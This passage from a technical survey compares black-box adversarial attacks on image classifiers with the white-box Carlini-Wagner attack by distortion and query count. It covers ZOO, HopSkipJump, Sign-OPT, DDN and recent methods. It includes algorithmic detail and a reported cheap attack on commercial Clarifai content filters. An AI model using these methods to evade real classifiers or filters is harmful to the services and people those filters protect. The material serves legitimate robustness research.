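| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 25.3%, distortion 2.97 | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 5.3%, distortion 5.74 | 11.5% |

Carlini-Wagner succeeded every time it attacked the target directly, so these failures come from differences between the two networks. The high distortion is partly deliberate, because Chen and colleagues set the confidence $\kappa$ to 20 to make the examples transfer better and allowed the fast gradient sign method to change each pixel value by as much as 0.4.

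A poor substitute model makes transfer attacks look weaker than they can be. In their supplementary tests, Bhagoji and colleagues transferred examples between fully trained networks under a fixed L∞ limit. With an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, 99% of untargeted CIFAR-10 examples fooled the second network. Their average L2 distortion was about 1.08 on the [0,1] scale, about four times the 0.26 for an attack that estimated the target's own gradient and always succeeded. Neither attack was designed to minimise L2.

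Targeted transfer was harder, working on MNIST at most 54.5% of the time from one local network and 76.7% from two attacked together. Adding a third network with a very different design made the results worse. With the cross-entropy loss, untargeted success fell from 95.0% to 73.5%.

### From less distortion to fewer queries

ZOO left little room to improve distortion on small images, but it needed an enormous number of queries. Most of its successors kept the penalty based on the logit gap and were designed to reduce it with fewer queries.

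Bhagoji and colleagues estimated one slope for a whole group of pixels. Nudging 8 pixels together gives their average slope in two queries instead of sixteen, but treats all eight alike. They also nudged images along their principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation between typical images, which requires a sample of similar data. With these shortcuts, an iterative attack succeeded nearly every time with around 8,000 queries, 192 times fewer than ZOO on MNIST and 67 times fewer on CIFAR-10. Against Clarifai's content filters, they reached a 95.2% success rate with about 200 queries per image, which cost roughly 50 cents. They used the Carlini-Wagner loss function, but their white-box comparison was the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version, under the same L∞ limits, so Carlini-Wagner was no longer the standard for distortion.

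Ilyas and colleagues replaced individual pixels with random patterns that cover the whole image. Their method, natural evolution strategies, adds a random pattern $u_k$ to the image, then subtracts it, and uses the difference in the target's probability to decide how much weight to give the pattern:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left[F(x + \sigma u_k)_t - F(x - \sigma u_k)_t\right] u_k$$

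Here $n$ is the number of patterns and $\sigma$ is the size of the nudge. The two-pixel margin, whose gradient is $(3, 4)$, has slope 7 along the pattern $(1, 1)$ and slope −1 along $(1, -1)$. Multiplying each pattern by its slope gives $(7, 7)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which average to the true gradient. Using two patterns for two pixels saves no queries, so the saving has to come from using fewer patterns than pixels. The first pattern alone gives $(7, 7)$, which is inaccurate but still points uphill. On a large image, a few dozen patterns give a very noisy estimate that is right on average, and many noisy steps take fewer queries than a few exact ones.

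Ilyas and colleagues estimated that their method needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than ZOO. Its task was also easier because it was allowed more distortion. It could change every value of an Inception v3 input by up to 0.05, for an L2 distortion of up to 25.9. Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged an L2 distortion of 0.96 for a random target on the same network.

*Prior Convictions*, also published in 2018, improved the gradient estimates by using prior knowledge about the gradients. It credits Chen and colleagues with the first black-box attack based on simple finite differences, but describes their attack, ZOO, as a version of projected gradient descent, the standard fixed-budget attack. That description omits ZOO's original aim, which was to match the distortion of Carlini-Wagner.

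*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018), which shares several authors with ZOO, stayed closer to ZOO and kept its objective, including the L2 term. The attack first estimates the gradient along one random direction per step, which takes only two queries. After its first success, it switches to more accurate estimates to reduce the distortion. Like ZOO on ImageNet, it searches a small space, and it enlarges the result by interpolation or with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them.

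They also prove a bound on the error of the random estimates, but it is too loose to guarantee accuracy. With few directions per step, the bound on the mean squared error is about four times the squared length of the gradient. An estimate that was always zero would have an error of only one times that. The case for the method is therefore experimental. These are the results for 50 ImageNet photographs with random targets:

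| | ZOO | AutoZOOM with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 76% | 100% |
| Mean queries to first success | 2,226,405 | 13,525 |
| Distortion per pixel at first success | 0.0000425 | 0.000136 |

The number of queries fell by 99.4%, while the distortion per pixel rose by a factor of 3.2. If that measure averages squared changes, as the objective does, the L2 norm of the change rose by a factor of about 1.8. ZOO's average again covers only its successes, presumably the easier images, so the true increase may be smaller.

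Tu and colleagues also report that AutoZOOM needs at least 93% fewer queries than ZOO when both attacks have to reach the same distortion. On ImageNet they set that distortion at 0.0002 per pixel, nearly five times ZOO's average at its first success, so the result there doesn't show that AutoZOOM can reach ZOO's usual distortion with so few queries. The tables don't include Carlini-Wagner. Untargeted attacks needed an average of only 99 queries on MNIST, 86 on CIFAR-10 and 1,695 on ImageNet before the first success.

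Query counts depend heavily on when an attack stops. For targeted attacks on MNIST, Tu and colleagues report that ZOO averages between 13,000 and 36,000 queries, far below the 1.5 million that Bhagoji and colleagues cite. Tu and colleagues stopped counting at the first success and ran ZOO in a smaller search space. A complete run spends most of its queries shrinking a change that already fools the model, and this is the stage that matters for a comparison with Carlini-Wagner.

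The starting value of $c$ has a similar effect. When Tu and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 10 on MNIST, ZOO needed 63% fewer queries for its first success, but the distortion per pixel at that point was 39% higher.

In *ZO-AdaMM*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) combined Adam-style steps with random directions, and they still tracked L2 distortion alongside the attack loss on Inception v3. Their attack succeeded faster than six other methods that estimate gradients, with relatively small changes to the images. They also searched for a single change that would fool the network on 100 images at once. After 40,000 iterations, ZO-AdaMM had succeeded on 84% of the images with a distortion of 6.2, against 74% and 8.2 for a version of the Ilyas attack. Their theory suggests that queries remained the main concern because, in the worst case, the method converges more slowly than its white-box counterpart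 by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of input values, or about 518 for Inception v3.

### Score-based attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly treats distortion as a limit to stay within. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines a score-based attack by its budgets for queries and for the size of the change. The attack succeeds if it makes the margin negative before the queries run out. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) also sets a query budget, and cites ZOO as one source of the loss widely used in these attacks. Such definitions keep the penalty from Carlini-Wagner but drop the distance term.

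*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) divides score-based attacks into those that estimate a gradient and those that use random search. Random-search attacks try random changes and keep those that lower the correct class's score. Square Attack is the best-known example.

All three papers propose defences, and scores are an obvious place to defend because a service can alter them slightly without changing the label. In the two-pixel example, the two queries differ by only 0.0006, so a random error of 0.01 in each score would hide the slope. The attacker would have to use a larger $h$ or repeat the queries many times. An attacker with the weights could switch the randomness off.

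Researchers are still reducing the number of queries needed to estimate gradients. Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, proved that a common random-direction estimate is identical to one used in REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. This suggested two improvements, which they combined in a method called ZoAR. The usual estimate subtracts the current image's score from the nudged image's score, but ZoAR subtracts an average of recent scores, which is less noisy. ZoAR also reuses queries from earlier steps, which reduces noise but introduces some bias because those queries were made around images the attack has since moved away from.

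In an attack on an MNIST classifier, adding ZoAR to the ZO-AdaMM update rule cut the average number of iterations before the first success from 6,530 to 1,100. Adding it to a newer rule that already reduces noise cut the average from 2,330 to 856. Qiu and colleagues give no distortion figures alongside these counts, so the faster attacks could have changed the images more.

Another approach is to generate a new image instead of adding a small change to the pixels of an existing one. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) steers a diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing noise, towards images that the target misclassifies. It also adapts six earlier score-based attacks to work on the diffusion model's compressed version of the image. In a simplified test, natural evolution strategies with 8 queries per step fooled the target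 in only 10 of 100 runs, because each denoising step pulled the sample back towards its original class. The paper measures the quality of the adversarial images both in comparison with the originals and on their own.

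## Black-box attacks that see only the label, measured against Carlini-Wagner

ZOO could imitate Carlini-Wagner because confidence scores change slightly whenever the image does. A tiny change to the image almost never changes the label, so an attacker who sees only the label measures a slope of zero.

Cheng, Le and colleagues show that when labels replace logits in the Carlini-Wagner objective, the penalty is 1 everywhere on the original input's side of the decision boundary and 0 on the other side. Only the distance term still has a slope, whatever the value of $c$.

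Labels are informative only at the boundary, where a tiny change to the image can flip them, so most label-only attacks first find a point on the boundary. They can start from any image with a wrong label. The label changes somewhere on the straight line between that image and the original, and a binary search finds where. In the two-pixel example, the image (0, 0.5) has a margin of −0.8 and therefore a wrong label. The line from there to the original, (0.6, 0.5), crosses the boundary at about (0.267, 0.5), which is 0.333 from the original. The nearest boundary point is only 0.2 from the original, and the rest of the attack moves along the boundary towards it.

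### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues does this with random moves:

1. Start from an image with a wrong label. An untargeted attack uses random noise, redrawn until the classifier gets it wrong. A targeted attack uses a picture of the target class.
2. Make a small random move sideways, so that the distance to the original stays the same, and query the label.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step straight towards the original and query again. Keep the new image if it still has a wrong label, and otherwise go back.
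4. Adjust the step sizes and repeat from step 2. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of all sideways moves should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the moves are too long. The attack has converged when the steps towards the original shrink to almost nothing.

Brendel and colleagues compared it with three white-box attacks. They used Carlini and Wagner's networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images each, and three ImageNet networks with 250 images. Their score is the median squared L2 distance divided by the number of pixel values. The table converts it to ordinary L2 distortion, assuming the usual input sizes for the ImageNet networks (224×224 for VGG-19 and ResNet-50, 299×299 for Inception v3):

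| Untargeted, median | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 5.74 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | 1.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.31 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.68 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The Boundary Attack needed less distortion than Carlini-Wagner on four of the five networks. So did DeepFool. The DeepFool result is harder to explain, because Carlini and Wagner had reported that DeepFool needed five times as much distortion as their attack on CIFAR-10. Carlini-Wagner's median of 0.15 is close to the original average of 0.17, but DeepFool's median is 0.13, compared with an original average of 0.85. A few very hard images can raise an average well above the median, but a sixfold gap is large, and the two groups used different implementations of DeepFool. The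 2016 comparison on CIFAR-10 is therefore weaker evidence for Carlini-Wagner than it seemed.

Brendel and colleagues may also have run Carlini-Wagner below full strength. They left every setting at its default, and Cheng, Le and colleagues say that Brendel's group used a single value of $c$ with no search. That doesn't quite fit the number of passes, which averaged 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward per image on ResNet-50. One descent with the default settings has at most 10,000 iterations, so the program probably tried more than one $c$. Nine full descents would have taken 90,000 iterations.

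Carlini-Wagner did better in all three targeted tests, with medians of 1.94 against 2.26 on MNIST, 0.30 against 0.32 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 against 1.22 on VGG-19. Brendel and colleagues say their attack was always within a factor of two of the best one, but in L2 terms the largest gap in either set of tests was 32%.

The attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50, whereas DeepFool needed 44 passes in total. Many of those queries went into small final improvements. In one targeted example, a picture of a Dalmatian had been changed to look like an ordinary cat after about 10,000 queries, though the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

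The attack also worked on two commercial Clarifai models that recognise brands and celebrities. Most of the changes were far larger there, at roughly 5 to 17 in L2 for a 100×100 colour image, and some left faint visible noise. Nobody outside the company could run Carlini-Wagner on these models, so there is no white-box figure for comparison.

### Searching for a direction

The Boundary Attack learns nothing from a rejected move except to reject it. Cheng, Le and colleagues replaced the random walk with an optimisation problem whose objective does have a slope. Their attack, OPT, searches for the best direction $\theta$ in which to leave the original image. The objective is the distance to the first wrong label in that direction:

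$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : C\left(x + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right) \neq C(x)\right\}$$

In the two-pixel example, darkening only the first pixel gives a distance of 0.333, darkening only the second gives 0.25, and the direction $(-3, -4)$ gives 0.2. The minimum distortion is the smallest value of $g$ over all directions. A small turn usually changes $g$ only slightly. For example, turning from $(-1, 0)$ to $(-1, -0.1)$ lowers it from 0.333 to 0.296. An attacker can therefore estimate the slope of $g$ by comparing its values in nearby directions, much as ZOO compares nearby images.

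Each value of $g$ requires a binary search, which can take tens of queries, and OPT averages over 20 random directions for each gradient estimate. Cheng, Le and colleagues prove that the method converges to a stationary point if $g$ is smooth enough. As with Carlini-Wagner, that point may not be the global minimum.

They tested 100 images from each dataset. These are average distortions for untargeted attacks, with the average number of queries in brackets:

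| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 1.11 (143,357) | 0.150 (220,144) | 3.77 (260,797) |
| OPT | 1.01 (126,486) | 0.145 (133,662) | 3.11 (237,342) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.99 | 0.101 | 1.94 |

In this test, which included a search for $c$, Carlini-Wagner needed less distortion than OPT in every comparison. In untargeted attacks, OPT needed 2% more on MNIST, 43% more on CIFAR-10 and 61% more on ImageNet. Cheng, Le and colleagues call the results on the two smaller datasets "slightly worse", but that description is fair only for MNIST. In targeted attacks, OPT needed 21% more distortion on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

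Sign-OPT, by Cheng, Singh and colleagues, keeps the same objective but estimates its gradient with far fewer queries. To learn whether a new direction is better, the attacker doesn't need to know its distance. One query is enough, at the old distance in the new direction. For the turn above, that point is about (0.268, 0.467), where the margin is −0.13. The label is wrong, so the boundary must be nearer than before. If the query had returned the original label, the boundary would be farther away. Sign-OPT makes 200 such tests in random directions $u_q$ and combines the answers:

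$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \text{sign}\big(g(\theta + \epsilon u_q) - g(\theta)\big)\, u_q$$

The estimate is crude. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, calculated how well it lines up with the true gradient when the random directions are perpendicular to one another. The expected cosine of the angle between the two is about

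$$\sqrt{\frac{2Q}{\pi n}}$$

for an image with $n$ values, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means a right angle. With 200 queries this is 0.40 for an MNIST digit, 0.20 for a CIFAR-10 picture and only 0.02 for an input to Inception v3. Label-only attacks on large images therefore spend thousands of queries on steps that are mostly sideways.

### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, returned to walking along the boundary, but used the rejected moves as well as the successful ones. From a point $x'$ on the boundary, their attack nudges the image in $B$ random directions $u_b$ and calculates

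$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x' + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

where $\phi$ is +1 if the nudged image has a wrong label and −1 if it has the original one. On average, $\hat{v}$ points almost straight into the region of wrong labels when the nudges are small enough.

At the boundary point (0.267, 0.5) of the two-pixel example, brightening either pixel restores the original label, and darkening either pixel keeps the wrong one. Combining these four nudges gives the direction $(-1, -1)$, about 8 degrees from the ideal $(-3, -4)$. A step of 0.2 in that direction, followed by a binary search back towards the original, reduces the distortion from 0.333 to 0.249. HopSkipJump repeats this with more nudges each time, starting from 100. It also subtracts the average of the $\phi$ values, because a binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so one label is usually more common among the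 nudges.

The gain over the Boundary Attack was largest at small budgets. These are median distortions for untargeted attacks:

| | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet), Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet), HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
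| ImageNet (ResNet-50), Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50), HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright left Carlini-Wagner out of their tables, but in the text they compare their results with average distortions of 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. These match the figures Carlini and Wagner had published for random targets on other networks. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright say that targeted HopSkipJump reaches a comparable distance on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 to 10,000 queries, which is at least a comparison between two targeted attacks.

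For ImageNet, the HopSkipJump paper compares its untargeted attack with Carlini and Wagner's targeted average L2 distance of 0.96, and reports similar performance after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. Carlini and Wagner's average for the easiest target, 0.32, is a better match, and HopSkipJump's median was still 2.6 times that after 20,000 queries. The median for the targeted version was 10.95, and the paper acknowledges that this version can't match white-box attacks within 25,000 queries. It suggests that starting from an arbitrary picture of the target class may trap the attack in a bad local minimum.

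### Reading a curve of distortion against queries

Once a label-only attack has started, it always has a misclassified image, so an evaluator can stop it at any point and measure the distortion. Cheng, Singh and colleagues therefore plot the median distortion against the number of queries. The median covers all test images, so it avoids the problem with ZOO's averages, which include only successful attacks. A white-box result appears on such a graph as a horizontal line because the horizontal axis shows only the black-box attacker's queries, not the computation Carlini-Wagner uses.

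Sign-OPT's untargeted results, which here are averages, include examples of a curve that stays above the line and of curves that cross it:

| | Early | Middle | Late | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.54 (4,000 queries) | 1.18 (8,000) | 1.09 (14,000) | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.26 (4,000) | 0.16 (8,000) | 0.13 (12,000) | 0.25 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 23.19 (4,000) | 2.99 (30,000) | 1.21 (160,000) | 1.51 |

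If a black-box attack's curve comes down to the Carlini-Wagner line and stays there, the attacker needed queries to make up for not having the weights, but ended up with hardly any more distortion. The smallest possible distortion could still be much lower, since both attacks may have stopped at similar local minima.

On MNIST, the curve is flattening. Distortion fell by only 8% between 8,000 and 14,000 queries, and it was still 24% above Carlini-Wagner's. Once a curve has fully levelled off, the attack is usually stuck, and more queries of the same kind won't help. An attack using only labels might still do better from another start. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, it ended in two different minima.

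*L_p-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) refines the output of Sign-OPT by finding the pixel changes that matter least and setting them to zero. On MNIST, this left 47% of pixels untouched and reduced L2 distortion by 8.1% compared with earlier attacks given the same number of queries.

Some curves stop because the query budget ran out. HopSkipJump's ImageNet curve, for example, was still falling at its limit of 25,000 queries, so the height of its last point depends on the budget as much as on the method.

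If the black-box attack has a lower median than Carlini-Wagner on the same images and the same network, it must have found a smaller change on at least one image, because otherwise its median couldn't be lower. Carlini-Wagner therefore missed the minimum on that image. The black-box attack can also find smaller changes on some images without having a lower median, since a median, like an average, may not reveal those images.

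The curves of two black-box attacks can also cross. Cheng, Singh and colleagues found that HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT caught up and sometimes ended with lower distortion. Which attack is better then depends on how many queries the attacker can make.

### How high is the line?

All of these readings depend on how well someone ran Carlini-Wagner, and the published figures for untargeted attacks disagree widely:

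| Carlini-Wagner's distortion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, easiest target (average) | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 (Inception v3) |
| Brendel and colleagues (median) | 1.31 | 0.15 | 0.18 (ResNet-50) |
| Cheng, Le and colleagues (average) | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.94 (ResNet-50) |
| Cheng, Singh and colleagues (average) | 0.88 | 0.25 | 1.51 (ResNet-50) |

The CIFAR-10 column matters most because Sign-OPT beat Carlini-Wagner most clearly there, with an average distortion of 0.13 against 0.25. The OPT and Sign-OPT papers share several authors, use the same network design and report the same accuracy of 82.5%, yet the OPT paper gives Carlini-Wagner an average of 0.10. Sign-OPT's 0.13 would not have beaten that figure.

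Another sign that the baseline was weak is that only 85% of Carlini-Wagner's CIFAR-10 results in the Sign-OPT paper were below 0.5, although Carlini and Wagner had reported an average of 0.51 for the *hardest* target. Each paper used its own 100 images and may have used its own trained copy of the network, so this doesn't prove that the crossing is false. But it does make the crossing poor evidence that an attack using only labels can beat a well-run white-box attack.

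The two ImageNet averages for ResNet-50 are 8 to 11 times Brendel and colleagues' median. The figures come from copies of the network in different software libraries, and the papers may also have measured pixel values on different scales. Whatever the cause, the gap makes it unreliable to compare a black-box curve from one of these papers with a white-box line from another.

### Label-only attacks in 2025 and 2026

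Prior-OPT, a label-only attack by Ma and colleagues, uses the Carlini-Wagner penalty in a new way. The attacker has a substitute network with known weights. The attack finds where the current direction crosses the *substitute's* boundary and calculates the gradient of the gap between logits there. Ma and colleagues prove that this gradient is proportional to the gradient of $g$ for the substitute, which suggests a good direction to test on the real target. Prior-OPT combines such suggestions with random directions and uses queries to decide how much weight to give each suggestion, so a poor substitute does less harm.

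Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, added momentum. Their attack, ARS-OPT, estimates the gradient slightly ahead of the current direction, where its recent steps are leading. A second version, PARS-OPT, also uses substitute networks. They compared both with 13 other label-only attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. These are some of the average distortions on Inception-v4:

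| | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 |
| ARS-OPT in a smaller search space | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 |
| PARS-OPT with two substitutes | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 |

Momentum alone didn't help the untargeted attack on this network, where ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT. The large gains came from searching a smaller space or from using substitute networks, which not every attacker has. In targeted attacks, momentum reduced the distortion by 22%. Xu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. After 10,000 untargeted queries, the average distortion was 35.71 for Sign-OPT and 8.38 for PARS-OPT.

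Their ImageNet and CLIP tables contain no white-box attack, so they show which label-only attack is best but not how much it could still improve. As a rough guide, the best untargeted distortion on Inception-v4, 3.05, is nearly ten times Carlini and Wagner's easiest-target average on the older Inception v3. Xu and colleagues also count any distortion below $\sqrt{0.001n}$ as a success. This threshold is 16.4 for a 299×299 colour image, about 50 times the same average. Progress on these measures shows that attacks need fewer queries, but it gives little evidence of whether they can match white-box distortion.

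Other recent papers also focus on small query budgets or compare black-box attacks with one another. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) reports targeted results on ImageNet at 250 to 1,000 queries, alongside results for two versions of an earlier label-only attack that searches along a semicircle. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) summarises each curve by the area beneath it. This measure favours attacks whose distortion drops early, so an attack can have a smaller area than its rival and still finish with more distortion. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) minimises the distance to the boundary, as OPT does, but over a discrete set of directions.

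*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) limits HopSkipJump to low-rank changes. Its median distortion was between 1.30 and 1.49, depending on the variant, compared with 16.33 for an earlier black-box attack by Esmaeili and colleagues. This is a large improvement over one competitor, which, according to the paper, fails to converge even with extra queries.

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) searches the compressed codes of an autoencoder instead of the pixels. Decoding normally blurs the image, so the attack decodes both the changed and the unchanged code and adds only the difference between the two results to the original image. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, the paper reports changes six times smaller than those of the best earlier methods.

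Counting queries is also an imperfect measure, because it gives every query the same weight. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that some queries may be riskier than others, for instance if they return a class that the service's operator watches for. An existing version of HopSkipJump tries to avoid such queries, but makes about 10 million ordinary ones for every 1,000 risky ones. Its curve would therefore look much better plotted against risky queries alone than against all queries.

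## How close Carlini-Wagner comes to the smallest distortion known

A black-box attack that matches Carlini-Wagner has reached the white-box limit only if Carlini-Wagner comes close to the minimum distortion. On very small networks, researchers can check this with a verifier that finds the minimum. On larger networks, they can only compare Carlini-Wagner's distortion with the smallest that newer attacks find.

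### Small networks with a known minimum

Carlini, Katz and colleagues used the Reluplex verifier on 10 MNIST digits with all nine wrong labels as targets, which makes 90 attacks for each network and norm. One network had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training. Both had three layers of 24 units. These are the results for the searches that finished:

| Network and norm | Finished | Carlini-Wagner (average) | True minimum (average) | Average gap |
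|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

(The table leaves out L1 on the ordinary network, where only six searches finished. The average gap there was 35%.)

An average gap of 6 to 12% is good support for using the attack as an approximate limit, but none of these results are for L2, the norm that matters for most of the black-box comparisons. Carlini, Katz and colleagues replaced L2 in the attack's objective with L∞ or L1.

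The finished searches also weren't typical, since Carlini-Wagner's average distortion on the ordinary network in L∞ was 0.042 for those cases and 0.063 for all 90. When a search ran out of time, the verifier had often found a smaller distortion than the attack had, though perhaps not the smallest possible. With those partial results included, the average gap across all 90 cases was at least 6%.

In many cases the attack did much worse than its average, and the minimum distortion was 30% or 40% below the attack's result. A 40% gap means the attack's distortion was 1.67 times the minimum. If the attack did badly on an image with one target label, it often did badly on the same image with other targets. For a digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true minimum was 21% to 47% below the attack's result, depending on the target.

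The attack missed the smallest distortion because of local minima. In the worst cases, gradient descent started by moving away from the nearest adversarial example. When Carlini, Katz and colleagues first moved the image a small step towards it, gradient descent found it. Random first steps helped little, although Carlini and Wagner had recommended random starting points for this problem.

This kind of error matters less when people use the attack to compare defences. In the 35 cases where the L∞ search finished on both networks, adversarial training raised Carlini-Wagner's average distance from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3, while the true minimum rose by a factor of 4.2. The attack overestimated both distances by a similar proportion, so the ratio was nearly right. A black-box attack won't necessarily stop at the same local minima, so the error doesn't cancel when Carlini-Wagner's distance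 is treated as the smallest a black-box attack could reach.

The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls this verifier-based search the "ground truth attack" and notes that later work made it more efficient. But for networks of the size usually attacked in black-box papers, the best available reference is still the smallest change any attack has found.

### Attacks that don't search for c

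Much of Carlini-Wagner's computation goes into searching for $c$, the constant that balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* found that the best $c$ after nine search steps ranged from $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) to $2^5$ (32) across different MNIST digits, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values. A short search can therefore leave many images with a poor $c$.

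The same paper introduced an attack called DDN, short for decoupled direction and norm, which has no $c$. It controls the direction of the change and its length separately, and repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, rescale it to a set length, and add it to the current change.
2. If the current image still has its original label, make the permitted length 5% longer. If it has a wrong label, make the permitted length 5% shorter.
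3. Stretch or shrink the change to exactly the permitted length, then clip any invalid pixel values.

Cross-entropy keeps falling after the attack has succeeded, but this does no harm in DDN because only the predicted label determines whether the perturbation grows or shrinks. Rescaling the gradient also keeps its size from varying by several orders of magnitude during the attack.

In the two-pixel example, the nearest boundary point is 0.2 away. Suppose DDN has found the best direction and the change has a length of 0.21. The label is wrong at that length, so DDN shortens the change by 5%, to 0.1995. That falls short of the boundary, so DDN then lengthens it by 5%, to 0.2095. Each pair of steps shortens the change by 0.25%, since 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975. After 19 pairs, the length is 0.2002.

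Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) extended this approach to L0, L1 and L∞ in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. Their attack, FMN, first estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the margin by the length of its gradient. In the two-pixel example this gives 1.0/5 = 0.2, which is exact because the boundary is straight. On a real network it is only a first guess, and FMN then lowers the distortion limit if the network mislabels the current image and raises it otherwise. These adjustments get smaller during the run, so the limit settles.

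FMN also lets the change be shorter than the limit, whereas DDN always stretches it to the full length. Stretching the change works in L2 but makes it harder to explore good directions in other norms, especially those that favour changing only a few pixels. Like Carlini-Wagner, FMN uses the gap between logits as its loss instead of cross-entropy.

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) kept a weight on the success condition but adjusted it automatically. A standard augmented Lagrangian method solves the problem for one weight, changes the weight according to how badly the solution violates the condition, and solves it again. This was too slow for adversarial attacks. The paper's version, ALMA, updates the weight and the image together, so a single run can replace Carlini-Wagner's repeated descents. It also smooths the weight with a running average to prevent abrupt changes.

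### DDN against full and shortened Carlini-Wagner

The DDN paper compared DDN with three versions of Carlini-Wagner on 1,000 images from each dataset. These are average distortions for untargeted attacks, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (Inception v3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 values of $c$, up to 10,000 steps each | 1.396 | 0.154 | 0.469 |
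| Carlini-Wagner, 1 value of $c$, 100 steps | 1.592 (99.4%) | 0.173 (99.8%) | 0.986 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 4 values of $c$, 25 steps each | 1.738 | 0.192 | 1.581 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.456 | 0.150 | 0.383 (99.6%) |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.424 | 0.148 | 0.362 |

On MNIST, the full Carlini-Wagner attack was still the best, with DDN needing 2% more distortion at 1,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner needed 4% more than DDN. On ImageNet it needed 30% more, even though DDN had to round its images to whole brightness levels at every step. This test therefore supports the premise that Carlini-Wagner is close to the best white-box attack well for small images, but poorly for large ones.

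On ImageNet, DeepFool beat the Carlini-Wagner attack by even more than DDN did. Its median distortion was 0.27, against 0.32 for DDN with 1,000 steps and 0.40 for the full Carlini-Wagner attack. DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images, but the median counts failures as very large distortions, so leaving out hard images can't explain its lead. Brendel and colleagues had also found that DeepFool did better on their ImageNet networks, although Carlini and Wagner had reported that on Inception v3 it was nearly three times worse than their own attack.

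The full Carlini-Wagner attack also took over 35 hours for the 1,000 ImageNet images, compared with less than 10 minutes for DDN with 100 steps. Shortening it to 100 steps saved time but doubled or tripled the distortion on ImageNet, even though the DDN paper tuned the shortened versions' learning rate and starting $c$ separately for each dataset. DDN used the same settings throughout.

Carlini-Wagner did slightly better than DDN in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, with an average L2 distortion of 0.280 across all nine targets, compared with 0.287 for DDN. For the hardest target, the figures were 0.391 and 0.405. On ImageNet, DDN's targeted averages were lower, but the paper took the full Carlini-Wagner figures from the original publication, so the two attacks didn't run on the same images.

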